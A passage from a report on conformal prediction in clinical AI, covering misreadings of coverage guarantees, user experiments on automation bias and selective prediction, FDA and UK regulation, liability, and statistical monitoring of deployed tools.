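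The paper also presents a graph of risk against coverage as evidence of reliability, but it defines risk as one minus coverage. Its finding that risk stays below 0.1 when coverage is at least 0.9 therefore follows from the definition and would be the same for any tool.

It also states that the calibration images satisfy exchangeability because the developers never used them for training. Keeping them out of training is necessary, but it does not establish exchangeability.

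### Dismissing the method too quickly

Hullman's fourth criticism is of sceptics who show that some prediction sets are unreliable for subgroups or under distribution shift, and then write as if this were true of every conformal method. She points out that some versions provide coverage for each diagnosis or group, and others provide it under specified kinds of shift. A hospital that rejected every conformal tool because "it only guarantees an average" might turn down one with a separate threshold for melanoma.

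Kladny and colleagues give some of the strongest warnings, but they still consider conformal prediction valuable when the calibration set is large enough and the hospital relies on the guarantee for a single calibration. Their worry about undersized calibration sets is plausible, but it is an opinion about how inexperienced clinicians will behave, which they did not test.

### Three experiments on how people use AI output

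Wrong descriptions in print matter only if they affect decisions, which experiments with users can test. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets on the general public. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of telling people how well an AI performs. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied clinicians who received either wrong AI predictions or no predictions.

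| Experiment | Participants | Task | Coverage figure shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresswell and colleagues | 600 members of the public | Objects, emotions, types of name | Yes |
| Behzad and colleagues | 272 US adults | Guessing incomes | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | Treating respiratory failure | No |

Only the first experiment concerns coverage, and only the third concerns clinicians. The second and third are evidence about AI advice in general, so applying them to prediction sets is an extrapolation.

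### Prediction sets on everyday tasks

Cresswell and colleagues gave each participant one of three tasks. Participants either chose among 20 names for an everyday object after seeing a photograph of it for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some worked alone, some saw a model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and told participants what it was. They preregistered the main comparisons, with 50 people in each of the nine groups, and recruited another 150 for follow-up tests.

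People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-item lists in all three tasks, and more accurate than people working alone. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three-item lists. The conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

The benefit depended on short sets. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with conformal sets averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did equally well on sets of a given size in both versions, but the second version produced fewer one-label sets, which were the most helpful. This is a problem for medicine because most of the repairs described earlier make the sets longer.

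Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage would suggest. On the emotion task, both figures were 92%. With three-item lists, the rate at which they chose a listed answer was slightly higher than the coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may better communicate when to trust them. The similar rates are weak evidence for this, because people could choose an answer outside the set in 8% of cases without those being the cases where the set lacked the correct answer. In at least 32% of cases on the emotion task, the correct answer was in the set but the participant chose another one.

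People given prediction sets also did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion comments, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people using its prediction sets. They couldn't adopt the model's first choice because the researchers withheld the order of the labels and their probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that a conformal set is better than a fixed list of three, but not that it is better than a probability, and most developers are choosing between a set and a probability.

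In the object task, the model was poor at recognising some objects, such as bandages and batteries, and people given prediction sets tended to do worse on these than people working alone. A clinical tool that is weak on a particular disease could plausibly worsen doctors' performance on that disease in the same way, even if it helps them overall.

The experiment also can't show whether the coverage figure made people more careful, less careful or neither, because everyone who saw a list also saw its coverage.

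### An overall average or information about the case

Behzad and colleagues come closer to that question, although they used accuracy instead of coverage. Participants recruited online used details such as a person's age, education and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI made suggestions in 40 such cases and was right in 32 of them. One group saw only its suggestions. Another also read that it was correct 80% of the time, a third saw its confidence in each suggestion, and a fourth saw its accuracy on similar people. A fifth group had no AI.

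| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

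The overall accuracy figure made people more willing to follow the AI but didn't help them choose when to do so. Compared with people who saw only the AI's suggestion, their odds of following it were about a third higher whether it was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. A marginal coverage figure might well have a similar effect, since it is also an average that is the same for every case.

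Information about the case was more useful, but it could also mislead. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was suitably low in four and too high in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's suggestion, those who also saw its confidence had 39% lower odds of following the wrong suggestion when confidence was low, but 2.8 times the odds when it was too high. For people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases, the odds were 45% lower in the first four cases and 1.9 times as high in the other four. A wrong one-label set resembles an overconfident error, so doctors who have learned to trust short sets could be especially likely to accept it.

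*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same four researchers and Alison Butler of Harbor UCLA Medical Center, draws lessons from these results for physicians. Its abstract says the benefit came from information about performance on similar cases, which was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results don't support that emphasis. People who saw ordinary confidence scores had the highest average, and the difference between the two groups was small. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed it more often than people who didn't. The abstract also doesn't mention that the participants were members of the public guessing incomes, which a physician would want to know before applying the advice.

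### Clinicians with a wrong prediction or none

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues measured it in clinicians from nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen or failure to clear carbon dioxide. Common causes of the condition include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each has its own standard treatment, and a patient may have several of them or none.

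Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients and chose treatments, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diseases. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and the other 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. Withholding scores this way is selective prediction, the design recommended earlier as an alternative to relying on one-label sets.

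The results below are for the diseases where the model was usually wrong:

| | No AI | AI score shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, which is a large automation bias. Abstention recovered about five of those points, and the remaining difference from working alone was not statistically significant. Abstention brought unnecessary treatments back to their original level, but the recovery was incomplete because clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% when they worked alone. Clinicians who saw the wrong scores missed about as many, so abstention was no better or worse than showing the errors in this respect.

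Researchers often simulate the benefit of selective prediction by assuming that doctors perform as they would without AI when the tool abstains. But a guarantee about accepted predictions doesn't cover those cases. Conformal triage of CT scans, for example, limits errors only among the scans the tool classifies. If clinicians treat the remaining patients less well than they would without AI, part of the benefit is lost even if the guarantee holds.

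Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take an abstention as a sign that the disease is absent, or may give more weight to the diseases whose scores they can see. A prediction set could have a similar effect, since it also shows some diagnoses and leaves out others. Fatigue could also explain some of the extra missed treatments in both groups, because the cases without AI always came first.

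The researchers decided which scores to hide by checking them against the patients' true diagnoses. The abstention rule withheld all the scores in the misleading group, and about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A deployed tool can't do this because it doesn't know the diagnosis. It would let some wrong predictions through and probably hide more of the correct ones. The 55% is therefore probably optimistic for this kind of design, although the experiment isolates how clinicians react to an abstention.

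Model abstentions may affect clinicians less if they have used clinical decision support before. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used it in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when the model abstained, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. But the study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The study was also an online survey, so nobody was responsible for a real patient.

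Clinicians' reports of trust are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In the blood-cell study, three specialists rated 150 heat maps showing which parts of a cell image had influenced the model. They reported more trust after seeing the heat map in 130 cases and less in two. Yet the paper also reports that trust fell in nine of the 15 cases where the model was wrong, which contradicts the total of two. Even if the count of nine is correct, trust stayed the same or rose in the other six cases where the model was wrong.

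### What clinicians take "90% coverage" to mean

None of these experiments asked clinicians what they think "90% coverage" means. The four clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed described what they would like a tool to display, not how they interpret coverage. Claims that doctors misread coverage therefore rest mainly on mistakes in published papers and on a comparison with confidence intervals.

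Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which researchers misinterpreted 95% confidence intervals, and they regard applying a coverage guarantee to one particular prediction set as the same error. They also think doctors may at least find the idea of coverage familiar. But that familiarity could hinder understanding if doctors remember the wrong interpretation of confidence intervals.

Researchers could test this directly by describing the biopsy tool from earlier, which has 90% coverage and gives 400 of 1,000 patients a single label, and asking clinicians how many of those 400 labels are wrong. Clinicians who apply the 90% to each label would say 40, but the correct number is 100. The researchers could then show one group prediction sets with the coverage figure and another group the same sets without it, and compare the treatments the two groups choose.

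Clinicians who correctly explain an uncertainty output on a questionnaire may not apply that understanding when they treat patients. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians in the abstention group could not continue until they chose the correct explanation of a deferral, which was that the patient may or may not have the disease and that they should make their own assessment. All of them chose it, but they still missed more of the treatments that patients needed.

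## How regulators and guidelines treat uncertainty claims

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could catch some weak coverage claims before a tool reaches a hospital. The FDA's most detailed advice for makers of AI devices is a January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which does not mention conformal prediction or treat nominal coverage as evidence of safety. The guidance recommends that manufacturers measure the finished device's performance on patients whose data they did not use to develop it.

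The FDA's draft guidance on AI is not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. According to Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), the agency made finalising the draft one of its top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. It had apparently not published a final version by early December.

### What the draft would expose

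The FDA wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. It generally rejects a main analysis that relies on the estimate alone, and suggests comparing the lower end of the interval with a goal fixed in advance. This test is hard for a conformal tool to pass. If the goal is 90% coverage and the vendor tests 1,000 patients, the sets must contain the true diagnosis for about 920 of them before the lower limit reaches 90%. A tool whose real coverage is exactly 90% would pass about one time in 40. Conformal prediction is designed to give coverage only just above its target, so a vendor who wants to claim 90% would have to calibrate for about 93%, or calibrate for 90% and claim about 87%.

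A test of this kind also accounts for luck in the calibration sample, because it measures one tool with one threshold. The average over 100 random splits that many papers report does not account for this luck. The FDA also wants to know how the released version differs from the one the manufacturer tested, which presumably includes any new threshold.

If the test data include several records from each patient, the analysis should allow for the correlation between those records. The FDA warns that the confidence intervals may otherwise be too narrow. In the malaria study described earlier, the certified limit on the error rate rose from 5.4% to 25.2% once the researchers counted slides instead of cells.

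The advice most likely to expose a weak claim is that test patients should generally come from different sites than the development data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Choosing a threshold is part of development, so the calibration patients and the test patients would come from different hospitals. The coverage theorem would then not apply to the test, but this helps the buyer because the result shows whether coverage holds at a new hospital. Four of the five kidney-disease models met their 90% coverage target at the hospital in Vellore, but none covered more than 25% of patients in Boston.

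Pooling results from several sites can still hide a failure at one of them. If four of five equal-sized hospitals have 95% coverage and the fifth has 70%, the overall figure is 90%. The FDA recommends separate results by site and equipment, as well as by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, because "acceptable performance in certain subgroups may mask lower performance in other subgroups". Separate results would reveal a gap like the one in the invented dermatology clinic, where the tool covered 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients.

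Some tools let the user choose the coverage level. The draft recommends reporting performance, including subgroup results, at each setting a user can select. In the pancreatic cancer study, such reporting would have shown that the tool met its 80% target but missed its 95% target by about 10 percentage points or more.

Under the draft, manufacturers should also explain how they determined each patient's true condition, how uncertain those determinations are, and how much clinicians disagreed. A vendor that took its labels from a keyword search of old reports would have to disclose this. The disclosure would not measure how the labels affect coverage, but a reviewer would know to ask about it.

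### How a weak claim could stay hidden

A manufacturer needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for an effort to include "reasonable numbers". Suppose a skin-lesion test includes 20 patients with melanoma, and the prediction sets contain melanoma for 18 of them. The vendor can report 90% coverage for melanoma, and a busy reader may remember only that figure, even though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

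The subgroups that the draft suggests are not based on the number of diagnoses in the set. The biopsy tool from earlier, which was wrong in 25% of its one-label answers, could have 90% coverage for men, women, every age group and every hospital. Readers would see the 25% error rate only if the vendor reported results for one-label answers separately.

Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA warns about devices that discard poor-quality images before making a prediction, because those images may be difficult cases. If two devices use the same diagnostic model, the one that discards more of these cases will look more accurate. The FDA recommends reporting the share of discarded cases and recalculating the results as if the model had got all of them wrong. It would help if reviewers applied this warning more widely.

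The same check would work for cases that a conformal tool flags instead of answering. On biopsies with rare tissue types, Olsson and colleagues' prostate tool was right in 92% of the cases to which it gave a single label. Counting every flagged biopsy as an error lowers that to 18%. That is too harsh a measure for a tool that passes difficult cases to a pathologist, but a buyer who saw only the 92% would not know that the tool had flagged four-fifths of the biopsies.

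The draft comes closest to inviting a nominal coverage claim in its passage on a device's public summary, where it says manufacturers should include "a description of the statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable. It does not define this phrase. A vendor could write "95%" because the developers set α to 0.05, and a doctor could easily take it to mean that each answer is 95% certain. Under a stricter wording, manufacturers would report the measured coverage, the patients it was measured in and the error rate of one-label answers.

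The FDA also says that reviewers need information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs, and mentions studies of repeatability and reproducibility. These studies test whether the device gives similar results when someone measures the same patient again, with the same or different operators and equipment. Results can be repeatable and still be wrong, for example if a tool leaves melanoma off its list of possible diagnoses every time it receives the same photograph of a melanoma.

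The FDA's example of a public summary omits a confidence interval that the agency's draft guidance recommends. The example describes a fictional screening test for "Disease X" with a sensitivity of 87% (83% to 89%) and a specificity of 83% (81% to 85%), but it gives the positive predictive value, 56%, without an interval. A doctor would use this figure to judge a positive result, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. The example assumes that 20% of patients have the disease. If only 5% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 21%.

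### Misunderstanding as a safety risk

In the draft, the FDA treats misunderstood information as a risk in its own right. It notes that users may not realise how performance differs between subtypes of a disease and can misinterpret the output of complex models. It recommends checking whether users can understand the information and apply it in actual clinical decisions. A manufacturer who did this for a conformal tool would have to find out whether clinicians think 90% coverage applies to each patient, which none of the experiments in the previous section tested.

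But the FDA expects a formal report on such tests only if a device involves a critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. Reading a one-label set before deciding against a biopsy seems to qualify, but a manufacturer might argue that the doctor makes the decision and the software only assists.

According to the draft, warning users about a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in some group of patients, may not be enough to control that risk either. The vendor of the dermatology tool therefore could not count on a footnote disclosing the 62% figure to solve its problem.

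The main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret medical images is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Because the study measures doctors' decisions, a vendor cannot pass merely by reaching a coverage target. The study can also reveal problems that coverage cannot, such as lists of labels too long to be useful or doctors who follow the software when it gives a single, wrong label.

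The FDA also refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Coverage measures neither, so the two chest-pain tools described earlier could have the same coverage and very different risks.

A manufacturer following the standard would have to examine each hazard separately. For a chest-pain tool, these would include a missed heart attack, an unnecessary admission and a doctor trusting a one-label set too much. An overall coverage of 90% does not give the probability of any of them.

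Under an older federal rule quoted in the draft, manufacturers must calculate risks "in both normal and fault conditions", including the risks from user error. A tool that produces prediction sets with 90% coverage omits the correct diagnosis for one patient in ten when it works as intended. Those omissions therefore belong in the analysis of normal operation, and a manufacturer can't dismiss them as rare malfunctions.

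A device's performance may change after it goes on the market. The draft describes plans to monitor changes in patients, disease frequency and input data, all of which can lower coverage. But the FDA generally does not require manufacturers to submit such a plan with a 510(k), the submission used to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for a high-risk device. A 510(k) device could therefore reach hospitals with a good coverage figure and no submitted plan for checking whether that coverage lasts.

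### Software that avoids device review

Some clinical software does not go through this review at all. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, summarise as follows:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
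- It gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets those professionals independently review the basis for the recommendations.

The first condition rules out the tools for skin photographs, biopsies and CT scans. Models that use laboratory values and medical history, such as those for fatty liver or kidney disease, might qualify.

In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that lets more software avoid review. Its 2022 guidance had said that a tool producing a risk score or probability could not avoid review. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* reports that the agency removed this statement and added an example of an acceptable risk score. The data used in the score must still have established relevance to the recommendation.

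The other change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, only software that offered a list of options could qualify. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, a policy known as enforcement discretion. McDermott Will & Schulte describe such software as exempt from the definition of a device. Danzis and Dworkin explain more precisely that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law, so a later administration could reverse the policy.

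This change matters for prediction sets because the same tool gives one patient a list and another a single diagnosis. A conformal tool returns one label when only one diagnosis passes its threshold, but that does not show that every other diagnosis is clinically inappropriate. Danzis and Dworkin note that the guidance does not explain how a developer should decide when only one recommendation is appropriate. A vendor could be tempted to base that decision on the coverage guarantee, although the guarantee does not apply to one-label sets.

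The condition about independent review offers more protection. It is meant to keep health professionals from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. If a tool returns only "no kidney disease", a doctor can check the laboratory values that went into the model and may disagree with the answer. But the doctor can't review "90% coverage" in this way, because it describes a group of patients and gives no reason for this patient's diagnosis. A vendor who presents the guarantee as a reason to accept the output encourages the reliance that the condition is meant to prevent.

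It is less clear how this condition applies to complex models. The guidance emphasises well-understood and accepted sources. Danzis and Dworkin consider this straightforward for software that follows written rules, but a poorer fit for AI that finds patterns in proprietary data. McDermott Will & Schulte advise developers to consider whether training data are accessible enough for a professional to complete the review, especially if the product relies on a large language model.

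If a tool does qualify, its vendor doesn't have to show the FDA any coverage measurements, and the hospital may be the only party that checks the coverage claim. Models that hospitals build themselves raise a related problem. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both leaving these models unregulated and treating them as commercial devices.

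### Recalibrating under an approved change plan

Local recalibration is the most reliable way to correct for distribution shift, but for devices that go through FDA review, it changes the device after that review. If each new threshold required a new submission, few manufacturers would recalibrate at every hospital.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued as final guidance in August 2025, offers a possible solution. A manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

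The guidance covers AI devices in general, so a manufacturer would have to propose recalibration in its plan and convince the agency that recalibrating is safe. A good plan for a conformal tool would state which patients belong in the local calibration set, how many the hospital needs for each diagnosis and how it will confirm their diagnoses. It would also set a minimum coverage that the new threshold has to reach on patients outside the calibration set. Finally, it would limit the size of the prediction sets, because the tool could otherwise recover its 90% coverage by listing almost every diagnosis.

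The separate test matters because a plan may authorise many recalibrations. Suppose 100 hospitals each calibrate on 200 of their own patients with a target of 90%. By the formula given earlier, each has a 1.5% chance of coverage below 85%, so we would expect one or two hospitals to fall below 85% even if all followed the instructions perfectly. With 50 patients each, about 11 would.

The January 2025 draft recommends that, if users must regularly calibrate a device to maintain its performance, the manufacturer describe when to do so and how to tell that a calibration is wrong or out of date. For a conformal tool, this would mean telling the hospital that a threshold can become outdated, which the hospital could not learn from a claim of 90% coverage alone.

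### Generative AI and the cost of a wrong output

Generative AI may need different rules, because the same model can summarise a record, answer a patient's question or suggest a treatment. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes no binding requirements, but Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal year 2027.

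The FDA's paper organises risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

Neither axis depends on how often the device is wrong, so a coverage figure cannot place a device on either. A list of possible diagnoses that omits the right one for 10% of patients might be tolerable if a doctor uses it as a reminder. The same omission rate would be far more worrying in software that orders treatment on its own, or that answers patients who have no doctor to check the list.

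RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the discussion paper also raises the possibility of a competency-based approach. The FDA has not settled on any of this. It received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as giving competing advice.

### Britain's National Commission

Britain is considering a system that would rely less on a single approval. In 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on healthcare AI, which reported in September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the commission's main recommendations. New models would first receive a limited authorisation, with close supervision, and a fuller one after performing well in practice. Monitoring would continue throughout a device's working life, and the public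 could search for a particular device's safety information, including adverse incidents.

The government has not yet formally responded to these recommendations. They would suit conformal tools, because coverage at one hospital in one year does not guarantee coverage elsewhere or later. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, said that monitoring requires honesty about how uncertain these systems are, because doctors and patients need to know when to question an output.

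According to the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), people want to know that someone has considered the effect of AI "not only on some people, or on the majority, but on everyone". Marginal coverage is an average, so it cannot meet that standard on its own.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes distinct responsibilities for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out the risk controls each must supply, so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For a conformal tool, such a contract could say who collects calibration data from local patients, who pays to confirm their diagnoses and who must act if coverage falls.

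The Commission also wants manufacturers to report declining performance and wants those that break the law to be fined. It is concerned that many AI products enter the market as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration. The vendor of such a product can make a coverage claim that no outside body has examined.

Incident reports alone would be a poor check on coverage claims. If a tool with 90% coverage omits a patient's cancer, the vendor can reply that the tool is expected to miss one patient in ten. If a hospital has used the tool on 1,000 patients, 100 reports of missed diagnoses are consistent with the claim, but if it has used the tool on only 500, coverage was at most 80%. Investigators therefore need to know how many patients the tool was used on, how many diagnoses it missed, and which ones.

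The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's regulators of health professionals, wants incident reports to distinguish, where possible, between poor product performance and problems with how people used the product, including misunderstood outputs. The distinction would be useful, but it could unfairly shift blame from vendors to users. If a doctor relies on a prediction set with a single, incorrect label because the vendor's brochure promised 90% certainty, the report might record a user's misunderstanding, even though the vendor's wording caused it.

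### Who is liable when a doctor disagrees with the tool

Courts have so far given doctors little guidance on what happens when they disagree with an AI tool. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to study this with mock juries. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both rates were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

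Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they learned the AI's error rate. But a tool that returns lists has more than one error rate a jury could hear. Suppose a tool with 90% coverage lists an average of three diagnoses for each of 1,000 patients. At most one diagnosis per patient counts as correct, so 900 of the 3,000 listed diagnoses are right and 2,100, or 70%, are wrong. A lawyer could tell the jury that the tool was "90% reliable" and had listed cancer, which sounds like a 90% chance that the doctor was wrong to rule it out. A fairer figure would be how often patients had cancer when the tool listed it.

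Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, is concerned that doctors will protect themselves by ordering more scans and examinations. Prediction sets could make this worse, because a doctor may later have to justify ignoring each additional diagnosis on the list. Most fixes for uneven coverage lengthen these lists, so a tool with more even coverage could lead to more unnecessary tests.

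Agreement with the tool creates the opposite incentive. If jurors are more lenient when the AI made the same mistake as the doctor, a doctor may feel legally safer accepting a one-label answer than questioning it. The mock cases did not involve prediction sets, so jurors might react to them differently. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, although the checking takes time.

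Researchers at Johns Hopkins, also cited by Bettelheim, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. For a coverage claim, this would often put the blame on the person least able to check it. The vendor knows how many patients were in the calibration set, and the hospital can test the tool on its own patients, but a doctor with one patient and one list doesn't know the size of the calibration set and can't test the tool.

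The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations to have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that it has also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. The AMA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Britain's National AI Commission also agreed at its second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to the use of AI in healthcare.

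The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. For a conformal tool, such a law would help doctors most if it required companies to disclose the error rate of one-label answers and the coverage for each serious diagnosis. If companies had to disclose only overall coverage, doctors might still be unable to tell whether following or ignoring the tool was reasonable.

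## Checking coverage after a tool is installed

A hospital can check a coverage claim on its own patients, but most tools arrive without a plan for doing this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want statistical tests with known error rates to replace occasional manual audits. To test coverage this way, a hospital has to decide in advance how large a drop in coverage it will tolerate and how many labelled patients it needs to detect a larger drop.

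### A local test before use

The hospital first runs the tool on its own patients and counts the prediction sets that omit the true diagnosis. If the vendor promises coverage p₀ and the hospital wants to detect a fall to p₁, it needs about

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

patients. This normal approximation gives a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 69. For a fall to 85%, it is about 250.

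With 69 patients, a tool with 90% coverage should miss about seven. If the hospital rejects the tool at 11 or more misses, the exact chance of rejection is 8% for a tool with 90% coverage and 84% for one with 80%. If the limit is 12, those chances fall to 4% and 75%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that coverage is 90%. If the limit is 12 misses, a tool that misses 11 of 69 patients passes, although its measured coverage is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 91%. The hospital should record that interval along with the test result.

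To find 69 members of a group that makes up 5% of patients, the hospital has to go through about 1,380 cases. It can save some work by searching its records for members of the group and confirming only their diagnoses. One-label sets need their own count too, because if the tool gives 40% of patients a single label, a test on 69 patients produces only about 28 of these sets. Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten separate groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails by bad luck, so the hospital should repeat any failed test on new patients.

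The best version of this test is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients but does not influence their care. UC San Diego ran one for COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team of physicians reviewed the model's outputs in real time and adjusted the algorithm before the hospital switched on the alerts for nurses in two emergency departments. Adjusting the algorithm during the trial is sensible for an alert, but a hospital testing a coverage claim would have to start again with new patients after any change to the model or threshold.

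### Alarms that run continuously

Once the tool is in use, the hospital will want to check the results repeatedly. If it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new patients every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game.

For each new patient, the software calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of all nonconformity scores so far at least as high as the new patient's. If the patients are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on low p-values, which mean that the new patients fit the model badly. One bet in the paper multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 turns $1 into $1.45, and a p-value of 0.90 turns it into $0.60.

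As long as the patients are exchangeable, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A hospital that sounds the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. Nine p-values of 0.05 in a row would trigger the alarm, although most real changes are more gradual.

The alarm detects a loss of exchangeability, which may not affect coverage. In one of Prinster and colleagues' examples, a sepsis model starts being used on more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict. An ordinary martingale could raise an alarm even though this change is harmless. Their weighted martingale adapts to mild changes like this and raises an alarm only for more serious ones.

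Calculating the scores also requires the true diagnoses. A label-free version uses only the patients' data, but it detects only covariate shift. In another of the paper's examples, a new microbe causes especially severe illness in children. The link between age and sepsis changes while the mix of patients' ages stays the same, so the label-free version detects nothing. Running both versions helps identify the type of shift, because an alarm from the labelled version alone points to concept shift.

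The alarm can also lose power if it doesn't go off soon after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that the standard method compares each new score with all earlier ones, so the comparison group gradually fills with patients from after the change, and later patients start to look normal. Comparing every new score with a fixed set of old ones avoids this but adds a penalty for the limited size of that set.

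### Monitoring without diagnoses

Set sizes are available immediately and take almost no effort to track, both overall and for each patient group. Among Eniolade's kidney-disease models, XGBoost's average set fell from 0.97 labels in Vellore to 0.47 in Boston because it gave more than half of the Boston patients an empty set. A simple chart would have shown this drop, provided the software did not replace the empty sets. The same chart would have barely changed for naive Bayes, whose average only moved from 1.00 to 0.99 while its coverage fell from 98% to 25%.

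The hospital should therefore also count how often each diagnosis appears. This would have revealed the problem with the logistic regression model, which apparently gave every Boston patient the label "kidney disease" even though its set sizes looked normal.

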